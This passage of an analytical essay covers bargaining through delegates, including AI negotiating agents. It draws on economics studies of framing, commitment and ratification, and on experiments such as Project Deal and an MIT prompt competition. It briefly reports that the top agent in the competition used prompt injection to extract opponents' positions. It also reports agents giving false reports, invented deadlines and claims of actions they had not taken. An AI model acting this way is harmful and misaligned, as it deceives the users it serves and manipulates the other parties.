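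Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people are too cautious because they tend to treat each problem as unique and overlook how risks even out over many decisions. They argue that the same tendency makes forecasts too optimistic, because people base them on their plans for the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. A seller who approves deals one by one could make both mistakes. She might refuse the hard policy because she gives too much weight to a single impasse, or accept it because she is sure that her own bicycle will fetch $200. A standing policy for all her sales corrects the excessive caution only if the odds used to choose it come from past sales.

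The effect on a company can be large. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes a risk-averse manager who can invest $50 million in a project with an even chance of returning $100 million or nothing. The manager would want a possible return of about $170 million to invest in one such project, but only $103 million per project to invest in ten together.

Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who turned down repeated plays of a gamble accepted them once they saw the distribution of total results. They found the same pattern when university staff divided hypothetical retirement savings between stocks and bonds for thirty years. One group saw a chart of past one-year returns. The other saw thirty-year returns, simulated by drawing thirty of those one-year returns at random, 10,000 times. According to Klos, the first group put 42% in stocks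 on average and the second 82%.

Later studies suggest that the effect is real but less dependable. When Klos repeated the retirement experiment with German students, the two figures were 58% and 65%. Part of that gap came from poor arithmetic. Among students he asked to estimate the thirty-year returns, 49% of those who saw one-year figures gave reasonable answers, compared with 70% of those who saw thirty-year figures. Students with unreasonable estimates invested less in stocks. *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon* (2005) also found that business graduate students made systematic mistakes about the spread of results after 5 or 50 plays of a gamble.

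Klos also repeated Redelmeier and Tversky's question, and 75% of students accepted the five separate plays while 92% accepted the combined version. When he asked other students what sure sum they would consider equally good, the two versions got similar answers, averaging €2,988 for the separate plays and €2,954 for the combined version. He suggests that having to name a figure made these students think about the total.

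Other researchers have varied how often people see their results. In an experiment that Gneezy and Potters designed in 1997, participants decide over nine rounds how much to put into an asset that has a one-in-three chance of a 250% gain and otherwise loses the whole stake. Some decide and see their results every round, and others every three rounds. In the original study, those who did so every three rounds invested more. But Moher and Koehler, whose work Klos discusses, found no such effect when the gambles were similar but not identical. This matters for a principal because no two negotiations are identical. Beshears and colleagues also found no effect when the returns were more realistic.

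Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger then ran a much larger preregistered test with students in the Netherlands and Austria (*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, 2024). They tried smaller returns, compounding and longer horizons, and people took less risk under frequent feedback in every version. The result held across more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data.

A principal who approves every deal is in much the same position as the participants who saw every round, so she may well reject a policy that she would approve for the whole series. These experiments used gambles and investments, not negotiations, and they can't show that more risk is always better for her, but they give her a reason to look at the likely totals before she decides. "One sale in three will fail" and "you have a 7.7% chance of earning less than $500" describe the same ten sales. It may also help to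 ask her what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of all ten.

### When repetition gives no protection

Many principals negotiate only once, so no later deals will make up for an impasse. Multiplied by 1,000, the bicycle figures could describe a family selling its home, with a choice between a sure gain of $50,000 and a two-in-three chance of $100,000. The better choice depends on how large the stakes are compared with everything else the family has. If its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, it should prefer the hard policy only if it has more than about $30,900 apart from the gain on this sale. For the bicycle, the corresponding figure is $30.90. A family could share the risk with other sellers, as in Samuelson's insurance example, but home sellers rarely do.

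The company that supplies the delegate may judge the hard policy differently. If thousands of one-time sellers use its AI and their sales are independent, the policy is almost certain to raise their combined gains. Thoma illustrates this with a hundred repetitions of the rescue choice, where always taking the even chance of saving three has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people overall. Whoever controls many AI agents therefore has reason to make each of them risk-neutral, while a single user may reasonably want hers to be cautious. An individual seller still faces a one-in-three chance of an impasse under the hard policy, however many other sellers use it. Since the delegate is bargaining for her, the company's near-certainty of a combined gain is no reason for her to accept that risk.

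Having many deals doesn't protect a principal from variation if the deals all fail together. Suppose all ten buyers have the same maximum, perhaps because a nearby shop sells bicycles for that price. The hard policy then earns $1,000 two times in three and nothing otherwise. Its chance of doing worse than the flexible policy is again one in three, and the square-root seller again prefers the flexible policy, which scores 22.36 to the hard policy's 21.08.

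An AI delegate can link deals in this way even when the buyers have nothing in common. If it mistakes a common kind of counteroffer for a final refusal, it may lose every sale in which the buyer makes that kind of counteroffer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same language model can all fail at once on the same inputs, so adding agents is less of a safeguard than it seems.

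*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the problem in forecasting. Ten agents running on the same model answered fifty questions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.68. If the errors of n forecasters have correlation ρ, the group is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so these ten were equivalent to only 1.4. With agents running on different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, but ten of them were still equivalent to only 2.2.

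Correlation on that scale would remove most of the benefit of ten sales. Suppose the ten buyers all have the same maximum with probability 0.68, and otherwise their maximums are independent. The hard policy would then earn less than the flexible one 25% of the time, which is closer to the 33% for a single sale than to the 7.7% for ten independent sales. The square-root seller would still prefer the hard policy, but only slightly, by 22.54 to 22.36.

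Spreading the deals among AI companies may not make their outcomes much less correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models from different providers gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models make much more uniform choices than people do, even when they have no incentive to agree. None of these studies involved bargaining over a price, so a principal can't use them to estimate how strongly her delegate's impasses will be correlated.

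The other party's AI also matters. An impasse is easier for a seller to accept when she might still reach a deal with the next buyer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that when several decision-makers rely on one model, the same applicant can be turned down by all of them. The same could happen to a seller whose potential buyers all bargain through one AI. Her reservation value is too high if she set it by treating each new buyer as an independent chance of a deal.

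Correlated failures have one advantage, which is that the seller can learn from an early one. If all ten buyers share a maximum and the first refuses to pay $200, the seller knows that the other nine will pay $150. A policy of asking $200 and dropping to $150 after a refusal earns $1,000 two times in three and $450 otherwise. The square-root seller would score it at 28.15, well above both original policies. But the policy works only if the delegate sells the bicycles one after another. If an AI delegate negotiates with all ten buyers at once and they refuse $200, it will have lost every sale before it can lower the price.

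## How approving each deal changes what hard bargaining can achieve

The hard policy earns $66.67 only if buyers believe the delegate's price is final. A buyer who would pay $250 accepts a firm price of $200 because he expects no better offer. If he learns that the seller reviews each result and steps in after every failed sale to sell the bicycle for $150, he has good reason to refuse to pay $200.

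### How binding oneself wins concessions

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, started from the observation that at any price inside the zone of possible agreement, at least one side would have accepted a worse price rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. Neither side can defend a price just by saying it won't move, because it would if it had to.

He answered that a bargainer can gain by visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At any higher price he would now lose over $1,000 by buying, so he won't buy. A seller who understands the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has done this without lying, by changing his own incentives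 and showing the seller the change.

A delegate can serve the same purpose without a bet. Suppose a board of directors authorises an agent to pay $16,000 and no more, the board can't meet again for months, and the seller knows all this. The agent then can't pay $17,000 even if he wants to. Schelling wrote that a delegate can also make a position firm by having different incentives from the principal. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over an accident more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

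Each device fails if the person who could undo it gives in. The seller of the house might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The seller would then be negotiating with the third party instead of the buyer. A principal who can change her delegate's instructions at any moment is in the third party's position. The instructions help her only if she is hard to reach or has less reason to give in than the delegate would.

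### What it costs to rescue a failed sale

Suppose the delegate asks a firm $200 and, whenever a buyer refuses, the seller offers him $150 herself. On its own, each lower offer seems to gain her $50 with no downside, since the bicycle would otherwise go unsold. If no buyer expected the lower offer, her average gain would rise from $66.67 to $83.33, because the buyers who could pay $200 would still pay it.

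Once buyers expect the rescue, they have a reason to wait for the lower price. The buyer with a maximum of $200 gains nothing by paying $200 but gains $50 by waiting. The $250 buyer gains $50 by paying now or $100 by waiting. If they lose nothing by waiting, both wait, and all three kinds of buyer end up paying $150. There are no more impasses, but her average gain falls to $50, the same as under the flexible policy, so the hard policy loses its whole advantage.

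She might notice that a refusal no longer identifies the $150 buyer, since every buyer now refuses. She would then do better to ask for $200 again and hold to it. But that works only if the buyers believe that a second refusal is final, and they have just seen her reopen negotiations after the first.

Her gain could also fall below $50, because that figure assumes she still names the price after a refusal. Any offer above $100, judged on its own, is better for her than no deal. A buyer who knows she judges offers this way and makes the last offer can propose $101.

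Rescuing only some of the failed sales doesn't solve the problem. Suppose buyers know the chance that refusing the first price will bring a $150 offer instead of ending the talks. The delegate asks $199, a dollar less than before, so that the $200 buyer gains something by accepting. If the chance of a $150 offer is 10%, he gains $1 by accepting but an average of $5 by refusing. He therefore refuses, and the seller loses the sale nine times in ten. She does better to lower the first price until he accepts it.

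| Chance that a refusal brings a $150 offer | Average gain if the delegate asks $199 | Best first price | Average gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $66.00 | $200 | $66.67 |
| 10% | $36.33 | $195 | $65.00 |
| 50% | $49.67 | $175 | $58.33 |
| 100% | $50.00 | $150 | $50.00 |

If the chance of rescue is q, the $200 buyer will pay at most 200 − 50q dollars at once. The seller's average gain at that price is (200 − 50q)/3, so every ten percentage points of expected leniency cost her $1.67. Leniency can cost her far more if she leaves the first price unchanged. For example, with a 10% chance of rescue, a first price of $199 earns her less than either original policy because the buyer will pay at most $195 at once.

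The calculation changes if waiting reduces buyers' gains. Suppose the seller always rescues, and the wait takes a fifth off a buyer's gain from the later sale but nothing off the seller's. The $200 buyer's $50 gain from waiting is then worth $40, so he will pay $160 now. The seller gets $160 from two kinds of buyer and $150 from the third, for an average gain of $56.67. If the wait halves buyers' gains, she can set the first price at $175, and her average gain rises to $66.67. That equals the hard policy's average, without any impasses. If buyers are even more impatient, the rescuing seller gains more on average than she would under the hard policy.

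A principal can therefore rescue failed sales without weakening the delegate's bargaining position if buyers don't expect it or can't easily wait. Someone selling a single bicycle to a stranger may meet the first condition. A dealer whose customers talk to each other probably doesn't, and neither do the many users of one AI delegate if those users are known to give way.

### Contracts that the other side can and cannot see

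Economists call the use of a delegate to influence an opponent "strategic delegation". In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied games in which the players hire delegates to play for them and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai proved that suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. In such an equilibrium, nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

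For example, suppose two principals have $100 to divide, and each publicly promises to pay their delegate only for bringing back at least $50. A delegate offered $40 earns nothing by accepting, so the other side gains nothing by demanding $60. The delegates split the money evenly and always reach a deal. Other contracts could also support a split of $60 and $40. The theorem doesn't determine which contracts the principals would sign, and if each wants the larger share, their contracts may be incompatible.

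The contracts also need to stay in force. The paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent as a commitment device when the agent's instructions are irreversible. If the principal in the $100 example looks at a $40 offer, decides it is better than nothing and pays her delegate to accept it, the contract no longer protects her.

Secret instructions are weaker, as the bicycle sale shows. A delegate who says that $200 is final may be under orders or may be bluffing. The buyer can't see the orders, so changing them doesn't change what he does. The seller will choose the orders that serve her best given his behaviour, and he can work those out as if he were dealing with her in person. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) proved similarly that unobservable contracts don't work as commitments, because they don't change which equilibrium outcomes are possible, if it is common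 knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job properly and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

Katz also showed that secret contracts can have an effect when those conditions fail. For example, a buyer may know that estate agents generally work on commission and dislike long negotiations, even if he has never seen a particular agent's contract. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* later extended the analysis to sequential games in which both players can sign contracts. An AI delegate's instructions are usually secret too, so writing "never go below $200" into them does not by itself convince the other side that the firm is committed to that minimum.

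Even visible contracts may be open to renegotiation. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who can bargain face to face or through an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt talks with the buyer to renegotiate with the seller. Because this takes time, the possibility of renegotiation removes only part of the commitment, and delegation always benefits the seller if the players are patient enough. When the model includes a market where people search for trading partners, the gains from delegation shrink as searching becomes more efficient.

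This result weakens Schelling's requirement. The principal doesn't have to be out of reach for months, as long as consulting her takes some time, effort or money. Approving a deal with one tap on a phone takes almost none of these.

### When a required ratification makes a negotiator stronger

The seller's approval weakened her delegate because she used it to accept prices the delegate had refused. A principal can also use approval to refuse terms the delegate would have accepted, which may strengthen the delegate. Schelling gave the example of American officials negotiating with other governments. If the officials are free to make any concession, their partners may believe that the United States would rather concede than end the talks. But if Congress has fixed the officials' position by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to change it, the other side can see that the position is firm.

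The same thing can happen when a group has to approve a deal. In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) showed that a group represented by an agent may get a larger share by requiring a supermajority to ratify. But a minority may then reject a deal that would have been good for the group. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, which models two groups dividing a fixed surplus, likewise found that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires, and that the group's size doesn't affect that total.

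Suppose the bicycle seller's delegate would settle for $150, but every sale needs the seller's approval and she has credibly ruled out anything below $200. Buyers who can pay $200 will do so. The seller gains an average of $66.67 and loses one sale in three, as she did under the hard policy. If she is known to approve anything above $100, the delegate gains nothing by saying that it has to ask her.

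Humphreys worked out more general conditions in *Strategic Ratification*. In the model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and an accepted offer takes effect only if a third person, the ratifier, approves it. If she doesn't, the talks continue. All three prefer any agreement to none, so the ratifier's power comes from her willingness to wait for a better one.

A ratifier makes no difference if she would never reject one negotiator's usual offer to get the other's a round later. If she would, the negotiator whose terms she prefers usually gets more and the other gets less. In one of Humphreys's examples, two negotiators divide a dollar. Suppose each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, his formulas imply that the first to make an offer gives the other about 47 cents. Now suppose the second negotiator passes on a small part of his share to a ratifier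 who values next round's dollar at 99 cents today. The first negotiator has to satisfy her as well, and offers about 91 cents. The offer would stay at 47 cents if the ratifier received nothing or were no more patient than the negotiator she represents.

A ratifier can also leave both sides worse off. In another example, the negotiators are very impatient and each cares most about a different issue. When the second negotiator makes the first offer, satisfying the ratifier means conceding on the issue the first negotiator cares about most. The negotiators' scores fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. Humphreys regards such cases as exceptional because they require both great impatience and an agreement that is hard to divide.

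Whether approval helps or hurts the delegate depends on how the other side expects the principal to use it. It helps if they can see that she will reject terms the delegate would take, and that she can't or won't lower her standard later. They must also be able to accept what she demands, or her approval will only add impasses. Approval hurts if they expect her to take terms that the delegate would refuse. A principal who approves any deal that is better than none has set the lowest possible standard, so her approval can't make her delegate any firmer.

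### When both sides are firm

A commitment wins concessions only if the other side is still free to make them. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each of whom can make an offer final by signing it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they have bound themselves to incompatible terms and there is no sale.

A simple game over $100 shows how often this might happen. Each principal sends either a firm or a flexible delegate, without knowing the other's choice. Two flexible delegates split the money evenly. A firm delegate gets $60 from a flexible one, and two firm delegates reach an impasse.

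| | Other side flexible | Other side firm |
|---|---|---|
| Own delegate flexible | $50 | $40 |
| Own delegate firm | $60 | $0 |

It is better to be firm against a flexible delegate and flexible against a firm one. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side is firm and the other gives way. No deal fails in either, but each principal prefers the one in which her own delegate gets $60.

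If nothing settles who gives way, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. When the other side is firm with probability p, a firm delegate earns 60(1 − p) on average and a flexible one earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p is 0.2. At that probability, both sides are firm 4% of the time and each averages $48, which is $2 less than if both were always flexible.

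Larger demands cause more negotiations to fail and lower the average payoff. If a firm delegate insists on d dollars and a flexible one accepts the rest, each side is firm with probability (d − 50)/50 in the mixed equilibrium. With a demand of $75, each side is firm half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail, and each side's average payoff drops to $37.50.

If one principal dislikes the 4% of failures and lets it be known that she will accept $40 whenever the delegates deadlock, she has in effect sent a flexible delegate. The other side's best reply is then always to be firm, and her average falls from $48 to $40. If neither principal could hold out, each would get $50. Both would therefore do better with case-by-case approval on both sides than in the mixed equilibrium, but neither wants to be the only one who gives way.

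After an impasse, the principals still have $100 to divide. Schelling pointed out that both sides then have an interest in undoing their commitments but disagree about how, because different ways of undoing them favour different sides. Proposals known as safe Pareto improvements are meant to settle this beforehand. Whether or not it is rational to stand firm at that point, a principal who is certain to give way can't expect her delegate's firmness to win her anything.

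Most real commitments may or may not hold. Crawford (1982) studied negotiators who try to commit themselves to a demand and can back down at a cost that only they know. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford found that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium involves some chance of it if the cost is unlikely to be high. Commitments can therefore do harm even when they are probably weak.

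The $100 game can reproduce this pattern. Suppose an attempt to be firm succeeds with probability q, and that otherwise the principal relents and her delegate becomes flexible. If the other side is attempting to be firm, a principal who does the same averages 50(1 − q²), while one who doesn't averages 50 − 10q. The attempt is better when q is below 0.2, because both sides are then unlikely to hold firm at once. It is also better whenever the other side is flexible. If firm instructions hold only 10% of the time, each principal should therefore give them regardless of what the other does, and 1% of negotiations will fail. If q is above 0.2, an equilibrium exists in which only one side makes the attempt and no deal is lost.

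Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, let the negotiators choose their own demands and reached a bleaker conclusion. They assumed that committing to a demand has a small cost and succeeds with a probability q below 1. After repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative, they were left with one outcome, in which negotiations fail with probability q². If commitments succeed 90% of the time, 81% of negotiations fail.

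Their result is much worse because a flexible negotiator can expect so little. In the $100 game, a negotiator who gives way to a firm delegate still gets $40, so giving way is worthwhile if the delegate is likely to hold out. If the other side demands almost all of the $100, a negotiator who gives way gets almost nothing, and so has little to lose by demanding just as much.

### Setting an AI delegate's patience

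A principal can also make a delegate tougher without giving it a final price. In many bargaining models, the side that minds delay less gets better terms. These models represent patience as a discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, each further round of talks reduces a deal's value by a tenth.

Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a company with an AI delegate can choose this number. They call the value in the delegate's instructions its strategic patience, and the company's real cost of waiting its economic patience. The two are normally the same for a person bargaining on her own behalf. They can differ for a company with an AI delegate because AI models can exchange offers within seconds, while the delay that costs the company money may come from its own reviews and approvals.

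Their experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, for goods that cost 30 per unit to make and retailed at 60. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Among the factors that the experiments varied, the discount factors explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains.

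To find out whether a principal could profit from this, Liang and Xu set the strategic patience of one side's delegate to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They used 2,700 negotiations, 540 of them new, and divided them into 36 combinations of model, buyer type and first proposer. For each combination, they valued the results at the principal's economic patience and calculated the potential gain, which is the difference between the best of the three settings and the one that matched the principal's economic patience.

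| Economic patience | Side | Combinations in which matching was best | Average potential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | 74.81 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | 18.28 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | 41.11 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | 66.53 |

If the two sides chose the best quantity, they would have about 2,161 to divide when demand is high and 961 when it is low. The average is 1,561, so the first buyer figure is about 5% of the amount to be divided and the first seller figure is just over 1%. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the buyers' 74.81 runs from 29.43 to 130.17.

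The gains are also somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting for each combination after seeing the results. A setting may have come out best partly by luck, and the measured gain can never be negative. However, a separate test that accounted for chance confirmed that the setting affected payoffs for both buyers and sellers.

Telling a delegate to be more patient didn't always improve its results. When the principal's economic patience was 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average as buyers if their instructions understated it. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 and GPT-5-mini 234 when told it was 0.7. As sellers, all nine did best when told the true figure. But when economic patience was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers if their instructions exaggerated it to 0.9. A company would therefore have to test its own model in the role it will play, rather than tell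 every delegate to be as patient as possible.

Liang and Xu stress that they held the other side fixed and did not study what happens when both principals tune their delegates against each other. That limitation matters for this kind of choice. In the $100 game, an experimenter who kept one side flexible would correctly find that the other gains $10 by becoming firm, but if both principals acted on that finding, they would both get nothing.

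In the experiments, each delegate also knew the other's discount factor. Outside the laboratory, a supplier would have to judge whether a buyer's delegate was as patient as it appeared. If the supplier knew that the buyer's manager reviewed every stalled negotiation and was in a hurry to close, it would have reason to ignore the delegate's patience and wait for the manager.

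## What instructions given in advance do to an AI delegate's bargaining

A firm $200 is an unusually exact instruction. People who send an AI to bargain for them are more likely to tell it to "negotiate hard", which leaves open what it will offer, accept and refuse. Whether they get a hard policy depends on how the AI interprets the instruction.

### Asking for a hard bargainer

Anthropic ran Project Deal in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes to ask what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. One didn't want to come across as a haggler, because the other traders would be colleagues. Another told his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

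The delegates traded in four separate markets at once. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and it produced the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees learned which market was real after filling in a survey about all four.

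To measure the instructions' effect, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from sellers who had asked for it were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell. The p-value was 0.43, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise 43% of the time if the instructions made no difference. The items that sold fetched about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference fell to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could also easily be chance.

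The choice of model had clearer effects. In the mixed markets, employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Asking for hard bargaining may still be useful despite these results, because the p-values imply wide margins of error. For the chance of a sale, the 95% interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 higher. For purchase prices, it runs from about $3.30 lower to $4.50 higher, so aggressive instructions could still save a buyer as much as a better model does. The aggressive sellers may also have owned different kinds of things, because employees chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed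 markets.

Anthropic doubts that its delegates were simply bad at following instructions. One employee asked for the style of a cowboy down on his luck, and the delegate kept it up in its listings and its haggling. But a delegate can talk like a cowboy without turning down an offer. Holding out for a better price means risking the sale, and a model that follows an instruction about style won't necessarily follow one to hold out.

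Opus and Haiku could produce different policies from the same interview, and one of those policies led to the bicycle being sold for $38. Before a principal can endorse a policy of "aggressive" bargaining, she therefore needs to know how a particular model behaves under those instructions, including how often it fails to make a deal. Numbers seem to specify a policy more precisely than adjectives, since almost all of the aggressive sellers' extra $6 came from the higher asking prices they had named.

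Reviewing the results didn't reliably expose the weaker delegate either. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold, 17 put the Opus bundle higher and 11 put the Haiku bundle higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as even-handed, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These employees could compare several versions of the same week, which an ordinary principal can never do.

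### The habits a model brings with it

If a principal gives no instructions about bargaining style, her delegate bargains in the model's default style. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them, but not what they were worth to the others. The researchers replayed the same games with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models tended to propose cautious trades that conceded a lot, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them.

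Qian and colleagues also wrote a program that bargained much harder. It kept a probability for every combination of values the other players might have, and proposed whichever trade had the highest expected gain for itself. Its partners often refused its proposals, but groups of these programs still captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the three-colour version of the game, people captured 59% and the better language model 62%. The program's formula determines every proposal from what it has learned so far, so it is much closer to a policy that a principal could approve in full than any verbal description is.

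Two features of the game make the hard program look better. A refusal used up one of nine turns but didn't end the talks, so frequent refusals did not mean frequent impasses. Each group also contained only one kind of player, which leaves open how the program would have done against people who resent a lopsided offer.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a different habit in *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators and varied which side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement whether or not they had the leverage to justify it. The two studies used different games, so we can't tell from them whether language models are soft or stubborn by default. Either way, a principal can't assume that the delegate will adjust to her bargaining position unless she has watched it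 do so.

In some experiments, the principal's wording mattered a good deal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) ran a market in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, outcomes varied more than when people bargained directly. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with these results.

### Warmth, dominance and impasse

The largest test of written instructions is a competition run from MIT and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Its 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote one prompt for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so no entrant had the advantage of a better model.

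A second model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which told the agent to lie, issue ultimatums and never show weakness, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. "Therapist 2.0", which told the agent to build rapport above all else, scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth.

About 32% of the chair negotiations and 31% of the others ended without a deal. Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often. In the rental and job negotiations, the fitted deal rate rises from about 61% at a warmth of 25 to 69% at a warmth of 75. Completed deals were worth about 1,800 points to each side, and the warmer agent earned about 30 points less in them. When failed negotiations are included, it earned about 130 points more.

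A principal who looked only at the deals her delegate brought back would therefore prefer the colder agent, even though the warmer one earns more on average. In the chair negotiations, where one side's gain was the other's loss, warmer agents also made more deals, but warmth made no reliable difference to what they earned.

The evidence on dominance is less settled. Agents with 50 more points of dominance earned about 20 more points per completed rental or job deal, but there was no detectable difference in how often they reached a deal or in what they earned across all negotiations. In the later, published version, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

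The two accounts may be compatible if "aggressive" there includes being cold, since coldness predicted impasse in the first version. An agent can insist on its terms politely. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less against someone with very poor alternatives, who may keep negotiating however rude the other side is.

The entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may have been better in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in points between individual negotiations. A principal who knows that her delegate's instructions are warm or dominant can therefore infer something about its average result over many negotiations, but almost nothing about its next one.

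The competition found effects of instructions where Project Deal didn't, probably for at least two reasons. With so many negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues could detect differences too small to show up in a market with a few hundred deals. They had also picked GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed its prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried.

The prompt with the best combined performance was more specific than "be tough" or "be kind". It made the agent prepare for each negotiation by ranking its goals, setting an acceptable price range and a walkaway threshold, and working out what the other side might want. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than about 93% of its rivals.

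The agent that claimed the most value cheated by using prompt injection, which means its messages contained commands that got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" If a buyer's agent can order a seller's delegate to disclose her $100 minimum, no instruction about how tough to be will keep that minimum secret.

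In their preparations, the organisers found that 100 to 200 simulated negotiations per prompt were usually enough to identify a consistent winner. This suggests that a principal could run that many simulations and look at the whole spread of results before endorsing a policy, which would give her something more definite to approve than a description. If 32% of 200 independent simulations ended in impasse, the true rate against such opponents would probably be within about 6.5 percentage points of that. The estimate would be of little use if her real counterparts bargained differently, or if her supplier changed the model afterwards.

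### Instructing once or staying involved

A principal can also correct a vague instruction during the talks. Pan and colleagues used a framework called PRESENT, published in October 2026, to test how much this helps. Earlier tests of delegates, including SocialReasoning-Bench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench, represented the user only by a description written in advance. PRESENT runs the same negotiation both with such a description and with a live user, simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra. The main comparison took 11,200 runs across eight models and seven games, which included selling a car, dividing $100 and sharing out camping supplies.

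When no user took part, the agent's prompt contained the user's private values. When the user was fully involved, the agent consulted her at the start, could go back to her at any point, and needed her consent to the final deal. In a third version, she gave guidance only at the start. In a fourth, she was passive and answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". The other side never had a user.

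| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, description only | n/a | n/a | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Misconduct here means false reports, claims to have done something the agent hadn't done, invented deadlines and promises outside the scope of the talks.

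In PRESENT, guidance at the start is the closest thing to instructions given in advance, and it produced about half of the full gain. In a follow-up with four of the models, it produced a gain of 18.6% out of a possible 24.0%, or more than three quarters. The gain hardly changed when Pan and colleagues also gave the agent the user's private values, so the live user's advantage didn't come from knowing things the agent didn't.

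She gave the agent direction. In one published transcript, for example, the user tells it to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and to give up water before food or firewood. The written descriptions set out what the user valued, and in three of the games Pan and colleagues had deliberately removed instructions about strategy. The 13.7% is therefore a gain over fairly limited written instructions, and a detailed written policy might close more of the gap.

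The gain also varied by game and by model. It averaged 36% in a simple sale and 26% in the division of $100, but was not significant in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from the right swap. Across models, it ranged from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

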